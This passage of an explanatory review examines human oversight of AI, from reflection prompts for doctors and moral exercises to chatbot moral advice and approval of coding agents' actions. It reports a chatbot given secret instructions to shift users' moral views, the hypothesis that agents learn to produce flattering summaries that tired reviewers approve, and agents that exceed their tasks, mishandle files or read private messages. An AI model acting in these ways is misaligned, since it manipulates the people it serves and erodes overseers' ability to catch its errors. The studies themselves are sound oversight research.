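The three sources of questions also leave out the ethical part of the decision. They cover what is wrong with the patient and which treatment would work, but not whether a 28% chance of relief is worth an operation. That depends on how much pain he can live with and how he feels about the risks of surgery. A designer could have the machine ask "What does the patient want?" at every visit. This would give the surgeon a reason to ask him, but the machine couldn't detect whether the surgeon's answer was sincere or routine.

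Patients may distinguish between a machine that supports a doctor's thinking and one that makes the decision. Schaffernak (2026) used written scenarios about eye care to study trust in physicians who use AI. AI seemed more acceptable when it helped with analysis rather than the decision, or when the physician visibly remained independent. A reflection machine could meet both conditions. However, a doctor can look independent while accepting every recommendation, so patients' approval isn't evidence that the doctor's review is effective.

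### Choice and responsibility

A reflection machine leaves all the doctor's options open. Other tools support overseers by removing options that seem unsafe, and *Don't blame me* tested how this affects the overseers' sense of responsibility. The experiment was about drones, but the same question applies to medical software that blocks certain treatments.

The researchers analysed results from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared on screen. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system let them choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. In the first nine videos it never blocked the correct action. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced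 a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

People who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six actions. Those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Having no choice also did not significantly change how responsible participants thought the system's developer was, so they did not shift the responsibility they no longer felt onto the developer.

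The group with one action made the fastest and most accurate decisions, which is unsurprising because the system had already found the right answer. Reducing six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy therefore improved only when the person had no meaningful choice left, and the researchers question whether the law should require an overseer in such cases. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions in the group with one action and even less often in the other groups. Rejecting every action could not save the drone, so it was one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues exclude.

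The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But people can feel responsible without being in a position to decide well. If a system offers one safe treatment and one that is obviously harmful, the doctor has no real choice. The experiment also measured only the participants' own views of who was responsible, not whether an injured person, an employer or a court would blame them.

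Reflection machines could increase or reduce this outside blame. If the surgeon had dismissed a question about stenosis, the record of that question would make the missed diagnosis harder to excuse. This is fair if the surgeon had time to consider the question, but if the hospital allowed two minutes per patient, the record would help the hospital shift blame onto the surgeon. If the machine had asked nothing, the surgeon could blame the machine. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of a reflection machine also become involved in the decision, which can make it less clear who is to blame.

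### Too many questions, and wrong ones

Like cognitive forcing functions, repeated questions take time and can become routine. De Jong compares them to security warnings that people dismiss automatically, and adds that organisations will feel pressure to buy faster products without such questions. Haselager and colleagues suggest using reflection machines in assessments of work disability. The Dutch social security institute carried out 155,900 of these assessments in 2020. One extra minute for each would take about 2,600 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one doctor's full-time work. The institute could justify this time if the questions prevent enough mistakes, but not if doctors click through them.

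A reflection machine could ask fewer questions by responding only when a doctor accepts a recommendation very quickly or when the evidence conflicts. Haselager and colleagues' design can take in the doctor's reflection time, decision style and past decisions. But a fast decision may come from an expert who recognised the problem at once, and doctors may object to software that assesses their thinking. De Jong points out that adapting the prompts to each person requires assessing that person's competence, and asks whether the system, the organisation or the professionals should decide who gets the prompts.

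Whoever controls the questions can also steer decisions. Suppose an insurer's software asked "Have you considered a cheaper treatment?" whenever a doctor approved surgery, but asked nothing when the doctor refused it. Each question would be reasonable, but together they would push doctors towards refusing. A regulator could detect this by checking how often questions follow approvals and refusals, and in which direction doctors change their minds. Involving doctors and patients in writing the questions would also help, since an insurer has little reason to ask about the harm of leaving someone in pain.

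Even well-meant questions can, like any review, add more errors than they remove. If questions led doctors to correct 15 of 50 wrong decisions but abandon 19 (2%) of 950 right ones, the number of errors would rise from 50 to 54. Doctors could protect the right decisions by ordering a test before changing their minds. If they did this after 10% of the right decisions, 95 patients would have an unnecessary test so that 15 errors could be corrected. That may be acceptable for a quick blood test but not for a scan with a long waiting list.

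A reflection machine that uses the same records as the decision support system will miss some of the same problems. If the man's file had wrongly stated that he had no leg pain, neither system would have had a basis for suggesting stenosis, but the physiotherapist might still have noticed signs of it by watching him walk.

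## Moral exercises and machine moral advice

A reflection machine prompts doctors with questions after they have already formed a view. Some researchers would rather train people's moral reasoning in advance, in groups and without a deadline. Others have proposed a machine that works out what someone ought to do and tells them.

### An exercise borrowed from monasteries

Organisations appoint overseers to use discretion, but they often describe the job as a list of steps, much like the algorithm the overseers are supposed to correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) object to this in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* and propose training overseers' discretion through moral exercises. These are structured group activities in which people reflect on a particular AI system and work out together what to do about it.

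The method comes from monastic communities of the first millennium, small groups whose members differed in rank and outlook but had to reach decisions together. Before deciding, they practised discernment, which meant paying close attention to their own thoughts and feelings, to events and to other people. The theory comes from virtue ethics, which holds that people learn to choose well through committed practice, until choosing well becomes a habit. On this view, an overseer can't gain good judgement by reading a list of principles or doing a single exercise.

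Crafa and Scantamburlo also draw on the historian Lorraine Daston, who distinguishes rules that people execute mechanically from rules that serve as models. Someone following a model adapts it to the case and recognises exceptions, as when a loan officer ignores payments missed during a hospital stay.

The exercises rest on three pillars:

- Personal commitment and self-examination: participants draw on their own experience and conscience, not only on their technical expertise.
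- Relational understanding: they listen to other people involved with the system and treat their own view as incomplete.
- A structured but flexible method: a worksheet organises the time, and moderators adapt it to the group. The aim is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls technomoral wisdom, the ability to apply moral principles well in particular situations that involve technology.

In its full form, the worksheet takes participants through these steps:

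1. The moderators explain the aims and describe an AI application.
2. Each participant privately notes their thoughts and the values at stake, lists risks, and chooses the one that seems most critical. They then choose one recommendation in the same way.
3. Sitting in a circle, participants take turns to read out what they wrote, without explaining it. The others write it down as faithfully as they can and don't comment.
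4. Each participant chooses a recommendation that someone else made and reads it out, again without comment.
5. Groups of three draw up a shortlist. The worksheet asks them to look for the most frequent recommendations and also for one that the group has overlooked.

Participants write by hand in boxes that hold about 500 to 800 characters, so they have to decide what matters most. The ban on comments makes it harder for a confident speaker to dominate, and gives listeners no reason to prepare a reply while someone else is reading. Writing privately also keeps participants from anchoring on a colleague's opinion, just as deciding before seeing a machine's advice keeps people from anchoring on that advice.

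### Three pilots

Crafa and Scantamburlo tried the exercise with three groups between June and December 2024. In the first, 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan spent four hours on a virtual assistant the company was testing, which answered employees' questions using internal documents. Participants worried that it would draw on outdated files, that colleagues would talk to each other less, and that people wouldn't ask freely if they thought the company was monitoring them. They largely agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the tool's quality, though they had different ideas of what affected quality. The company used a report of the results in developing the assistant.

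The second group was 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany, who had 90 minutes to discuss a fictional university's AI tutor. To save time, the moderators left out the risks and the shortlist. Participants wrote detailed notes, but often in stock phrases such as "human in the loop" and "checking for bias". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the participants were less personally involved because the tutor didn't affect them. If so, people who know the vocabulary of AI ethics may still engage less with a system in which they have no stake.

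The third group, 15 students on a course about trustworthy AI at a German university, used the same short version. They discussed a chatbot that would offer students emotional support and advice on studies and careers. They wanted it to protect their data and to be only a first point of contact, not a replacement for staff. One student said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, whereas the group focused on privacy. Some participants in the second pilot had worried that unusual views would disappear in this way. Only the Milan group did the shortlist step, which is meant to prevent this.

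Participants liked the exercise. The Milan group, the only one to fill in a questionnaire, gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection, and everyone fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. Participants disagreed about whether the reading rounds put everyone on an equal footing, since some employees were uneasy about having people of different rank in the room. One participant had hoped to question how the company did business, but found that the exercise dealt only with what the company was building.

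The pilots do not establish the researchers' conclusion that moral exercises contribute to more effective oversight. They had no comparison group and did not measure how participants later supervised an AI system. Each group met for the exercise only once, although the theory calls for regular practice. The researchers who designed the exercise also moderated it and analysed the results, and they acknowledge that its effect on people is hard to measure.

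Participants also had a different task from most overseers in the earlier cases. They discussed what could go wrong with a system in general, which helps the people who design it or decide how to use it. A loan officer, by contrast, has to notice that a particular refusal was based on another customer's debts. To test whether the exercise helps officers notice such errors, a bank could assign half of them to monthly exercises and the rest to ordinary meetings of the same length, then compare how both groups handle test files.

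Some participants asked what ensured that their recommendations were morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that the exercise doesn't teach what is right, and that it is easier to describe a good decision process than a correct moral decision. But the result then depends heavily on who takes part. The students discussed a tool for people like themselves, while bank employees discussing credit scores could listen carefully to each other without ever hearing from an applicant.

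### Whether judgement fades without practice

The case for exercises is stronger if ordinary work no longer provides the practice. In 2015 Vallor argued that people acquire moral skills by repeatedly handling situations that call for them. Technology that takes over those situations could leave people less able to judge well, which she called moral deskilling. Bainbridge had made the same argument about the skills of plant operators. In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), Liu, Moore and colleagues, including Vallor, raise this worry about people who only have to accept or reject a machine's moral advice. An employer whose software had removed the practice would have to supply it separately, much as airlines train pilots in simulators.

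The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether the system was on. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did without the system in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

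Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each patient. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

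Another figure from the study makes deskilling a less certain explanation. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the system could make up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. From the first period to the last, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2% among experienced doctors and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% among less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences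 between patients.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors still had the system on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it is more like a lapse of attention in people used to having help than a loss of ability. The studies also counted different things. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

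Both studies concern a perceptual skill, noticing a small growth on a moving image. Moral judgement might last longer, because people also practise it at home and with colleagues. It might also fade with less warning, because mistakes are harder to detect. A colonoscopist can learn from a laboratory test whether a growth was an adenoma, but a loan officer has no comparable test for whether a refusal was unfair. The colonoscopy research makes moral deskilling somewhat more plausible, but it can't show how large or how common the problem is.

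### A machine that gives moral advice

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from the weaknesses of human judgement and propose an artificial adviser based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who has no personal interest in a case, feels no passion about it and always judges consistently. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would also take the user's values into account. It would give advice in the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", within limits set by moral experts, such as never recommending theft.

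Suppose a loan officer tells the adviser that nobody should suffer for bad luck. The adviser might then point out that she is about to refuse someone a loan over payments they missed while in hospital. She could follow the advice or realise that she doesn't hold the principle as firmly as she thought. Giubilini and Savulescu expect this kind of conflict to bring people closer to reflective equilibrium. They also think the adviser would increase people's moral autonomy by helping them act on their own principles.

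Liu and colleagues reply that people don't have one stable set of principles to enter. How someone judges a case depends on how it is described, what they have recently experienced and which features they happen to notice. People are never free of these influences, so they can't tell the machine their "true" values. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as useful because it lets people respond to situations they haven't met before, whereas an adviser with fixed values would treat it as a fault.

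The repeated kidney comparisons by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues suggest that this objection is partly right. People's answers seem steady enough for an adviser to learn from, at least in that one field, but they wavered most in close cases, where people would be most likely to want advice.

Liu and colleagues argue that even a good adviser might not help, because deciding whether to follow advice is a moral judgement, open to the same biases. People tend to accept information that suits their existing views and attack the rest. If an adviser learned from which suggestions its user accepted, it could start telling them what they already believed. Liu and colleagues also argue that anyone who can tell good moral advice from bad hardly needs the advice. That goes too far, since people often recognise a good reason they hadn't thought of, which is why they consult friends.

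Liu and colleagues think an adviser limited to medicine would be more realistic. Hospitals already have clinical ethicists who could help design it, and many doctors learn the same four principles: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. But doctors would still have to judge the advice, and could lose their own skill by relying on it.

### Contradictory advice about a trolley

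For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then gave these answers to people who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge to his death. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

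The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans and told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. They analysed the answers of the 767 who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice shifted judgements in both versions.

For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge version in May 2023 with 1,269 people who passed the same check. In some conditions, they kept ChatGPT's verdict but removed its argument. The table shows how many people thought it right to push the stranger.

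| Experiment and stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| December 2022, moral adviser | 72% | 17% |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| May 2023, moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| May 2023, moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot did little, if anything, to reduce its influence. Removing the argument made no significant difference either, so the reasons given don't seem to be why people followed the advice. Krügel and colleagues think that advice gives people an easy way to escape a distressing choice, and that they justify their answer afterwards. The interviewee who wanted a computer to do the "cold math" on kidneys described a similar relief.

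People also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. Yet the judgements they believed they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had received, which shouldn't happen if they could discount it.

These results don't fit well with the prediction that people will reject advice they dislike. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, but most of those whom ChatGPT advised to push him agreed. Perhaps this is because Liu and colleagues rely on research about issues such as climate change and Brexit, on which many people have firm loyalties, while few are loyal to a side in the trolley problem. Borderline loans and kidney ties are probably more like the trolley problem, so machine advice might influence people more in those decisions.

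The experiments may overstate how easily advice moves people. No group judged without advice, so each gap combines the effects of two opposite recommendations. The first experiment also excluded more than half of its participants because they had misidentified the adviser or the advice, and people who hadn't taken in the advice were probably less affected by it. The answers had no real consequences, and people gave them in a survey of about five minutes.

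### Studies since then

ChatGPT's answers from 2022 do not show what chatbots say now. When Krügel and colleagues reported their second experiment, they noted that ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides. It may still fail to recognise a less famous dilemma. Whether people remain as easy to influence matters more.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. Neither source easily changed some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed advice more, regardless of how much they trusted AI. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 younger and older adults counterarguments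 to their answers on trolley problems. Again, neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted how people responded. Teaching overseers to be wary of AI may therefore do little to protect them from its influence.

A chatbot can also influence people who haven't asked for advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, using a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, ratings in the lenient condition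 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strict condition, which applied to only 26 of the 47, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Very high or low ratings are partly due to chance, so people who give them tend to move towards the middle anyway when asked again. The average rating in the control condition stayed at about 5.4, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

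Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever makes it. But the possibility that people miss such manipulation matters for any chatbot used as a workplace adviser, since the employer or the vendor would write its instructions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which reports two preregistered studies of language models given a moral outlook, adds that some people are probably more open to such influence than others, but it didn't test which people.

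### Questions instead of verdicts

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would help people reason through dialogue. It might ask the loan officer whether she would count the missed payments if the applicant had been in prison instead of in hospital, and then whether she could defend the difference to the applicant. These questions would be about values, whereas reflection machines ask about medical evidence. With either design, whoever chooses the questions could steer users. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a wider move among scholars towards advisers that encourage reflection instead of acting as moral authorities.

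Liu and colleagues think this design suits virtue ethics better than an adviser that gives verdicts. A good human mentor eventually leaves a learner to act alone, but an adviser built to answer every question would keep answering. A Socratic assistant could have the same fault if the loan officer never learned to ask herself the questions. To show that the assistant trains people, researchers would have to test their reasoning after taking it away, as Pedersen and colleagues did with the colonoscopy system. The earlier experiments in which machine-generated questions improved decisions used tasks with a right answer and measured performance while people still had the questions.

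### Practice compared with advice

Participants in a moral exercise identify the risks, give the reasons and set the priorities, while the moderators provide only the structure. An artificial adviser applies principles to a particular case for the user. The argument over judgement is about this step, because it includes noticing when a rule doesn't fit. The user keeps the right to refuse the advice, but the trolley experiments suggest that people may exercise that right with little thought.

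Moral exercises take far more staff time than machine advice. The Milan session took 52 hours of staff time to discuss one application. If each of a bank's 500 loan officers attended a 90-minute session every month, they would spend 9,000 working hours a year, about as much as five full-time employees. With groups of 15, the bank would also need moderators for about 400 sessions a year. A machine adviser could comment on every loan file within seconds at very little cost.

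The same reach makes an adviser's mistakes more serious. One adviser with badly chosen instructions could push all 500 officers in the same direction, whereas 34 groups of officers will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out. If the adviser instead gave inconsistent advice, as ChatGPT did in 2022, officers would treat similar applicants differently depending on how they phrased the question. Groups of officers can also reach different conclusions about similar applicants, so the bank would still need a common policy after the exercises.

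The studies of moral advice involve many more people than the pilots of moral exercises, and they use random assignment. They show that advice changes moral judgements, but not that it improves them. For the trolley problem, philosophers disagree about which change would be an improvement. The pilots provide no evidence that the exercises change later decisions.

A bank could test the easiest part of the exercise on its own by having officers write down their view and their reason for it before they consult an adviser. Participants in both trolley experiments read the advice before they judged, so the results don't show how much it would have swayed people who had already committed to an answer.

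## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who delegates work to an AI agent often doesn't know which decisions will come up, unlike a loan officer who writes down a view before consulting an adviser. An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. The person gives an instruction and then sees requests for permission, or only a finished result. Any step could affect other people, and the request for permission may not make this clear. Most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from programming.

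### One task from instruction to result

Suppose a bank discovers that its loan system sometimes attributes one customer's debts to another. A developer tells a coding agent to fix the fault and notify the applicants it affected. The developer can exercise judgement at six points:

1. Settings: the developer chooses which files, databases and services the agent can use. Real applicants' records would make testing easier, but the applicants may never have agreed to have their finances sent to an AI company.
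2. Instruction: "affected" could mean people refused this month or everyone refused since the fault began.
3. Plan: the agent proposes to correct the records, delete the old ones and email the applicants. The developer can notice that an applicant may need the old record to contest a refusal.
4. Permission requests: the agent asks to run a script called `repair.py`. The request doesn't show that the script also sends 400 emails.
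5. Interruption: the developer can follow the agent's log and stop it.
6. Result: the developer sees the changed code and a list of passed tests. The tests check that each debt belongs to the right customer. They don't check a new line that records every gap in payments as a missed payment, even where the bank had agreed to a pause during a hospital stay.

The permission requests are the most visible of these points, but they give the developer little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, points out that prompts show commands instead of their effects. A developer who approves a routine-looking script authorises whatever code is inside it. Even a full description of one step may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie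 outside that action. For example, it is reasonable to let an agent read applicants' files, but letting it then post an error log on a public help site is reasonable only if the log does not contain those files.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week at work, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four forms of oversight:

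- A priori control: developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- Co-planning: they draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves.
- Real-time monitoring: they watch the agent's log and stop it if it goes wrong.
- Post hoc review: they check the finished code, run tests and ask for corrections.

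Developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. They found review hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to make a very small change, something like a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to check everything again, since the agent might have changed other things too.

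To cope, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. In areas they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit".

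A reviewer using any of the four shortcuts could miss the bank's payment gaps. The plan doesn't mention them, the tests don't cover them, and a single line is easy to overlook. A developer who knows programming but not lending would also tend to trust the agent on what counts as a missed payment.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Not everyone used them all the time, and one developer approved every line of code for serious projects. The interviews can't show how many errors people missed by using the shortcuts. Agents have also taken on longer tasks since the interviews.

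In a larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions specifically about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

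But about 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These figures are self-reported, and respondents may be less careful in practice, especially when they are tired.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents undermine the oversight they depend on. Agents can take harmful or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so a person has to supervise them as they work. That person is usually the user, who has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, logs and results faster than the user can read them. Users start to approve requests out of habit and, like Bainbridge's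 plant operators, lose skills they no longer practise.

Training could make this worse. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, counting each one as a success, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. People would then check even less, and the next round of training would reinforce the same style, even if no developer intended it.

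The evidence for these claims is uneven, and it is stronger for fading attention than for overseers losing their abilities. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's work on automation, studies of overreliance and deskilling, accounts by programmers, and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues (Passi worked on both papers). They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. The colonoscopy studies disagree on whether there is a lasting loss of skill. The training loop is a hypothesis, though Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them.

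The paper recommends six kinds of design, which it wants developers and employers to combine:

- Friction: besides cognitive forcing functions such as deciding first, the interface could ask "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a consequential step.
- Choice of decisions: the agent works freely within set limits and presents related changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement.
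- Monitoring: the organisation plants known errors and watches for signs of rubber-stamping.
- Training: overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Scheduling: they take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Roles: they have the necessary expertise, gain nothing from approving the work and have no targets that reward volume.

At the bank, the developer who approves the agent's steps may also have to finish the repair by Friday. Under the last recommendation, someone who understands lending and doesn't face that deadline would review the work. This would probably help the applicants more than another warning on the developer's screen, but it would use up some of the time the agent saved. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the designs on agents. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

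They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference explains why adapting to agents is harder, but people may adapt by supervising differently instead of reading every request.

### What a 97% approval rate means

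In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. Part of the change may be due to people switching off a default setting they had never wanted.

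One explanation for the high approval rate is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get so many requests. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, another maker of coding agents. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Among the 290 reports of mishandled files, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. (A collection of failures can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.)

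The other explanation is that users are right to approve, because most requests are harmless. The Anthropic researchers estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. If a user should refuse 8 of every 1,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.2%, almost as many as someone who approved everything unread. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which doesn't show that they would spot a harmful command.

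Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people click through requests, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. The two explanations are compatible. After hundreds of harmless requests, people learn that reading them is a waste of time, and then approve the harmful one. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because most testers missed the command even after seeing few prompts.

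### Asking less often

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval only for consequential or irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states this as a principle for the company's coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access to everything else, and needs approval to act outside it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who become more likely to approve actions as they tire. Asking such reviewers about every action can be less safe than asking selectively. The study used real data on agents' actions but no human reviewers, so its result depends on the model's assumption about how quickly people tire. The benefit may be limited, judging by Anthropic's testers. Even if shorter sessions kept everyone rejecting dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, people would still approve about five out of six.

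Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested selective asking on 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

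One group approved every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the group for approval. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
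| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of requests for excessive actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model referred all seven excessive actions to the user, but people who received ten requests blocked no more of these actions than people who received 18. Having fewer requests may have made no difference because 18 were too few to tire anyone.

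People who set their own rules did worse, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant requested. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risks. The comparison of approval rates is slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" for an action didn't get requests for it, so the more permissive participants answered them. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random.

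In this experiment, approving an action isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide they want it even though they hadn't asked for it. Reading private messages is different because it affects the other people in the conversation. Of the participants asked to approve every action, 35% let the agent read the messages, compared with 74% of those who got the request under their own rules.

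### Plans and summaries

Another remedy is to have people approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. In coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, users already made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and how to approach it, but only 20% of those about how to carry it out. A plan can also make an ethical question easier to see. A developer who reads "Delete the old records" in a plan may think about applicants who want to contest a refusal, whereas the command that deletes the records looks like any other command.

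Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it, and the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often assumed that it would. Checkpoints during the task could reveal a departure from the plan earlier than a single confirmation at the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred such checkpoints to a single final confirmation, but this doesn't establish that they caught more mistakes.

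People also need a summary they can check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that users get the most information when they approve plans or edits to files, where the software can show the text before and after. For the most common kind of request, they usually see only a raw command on one line. A better prompt for the bank's script would show that the script will email 400 applicants. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users whether they can undo an action, and letting them refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach.

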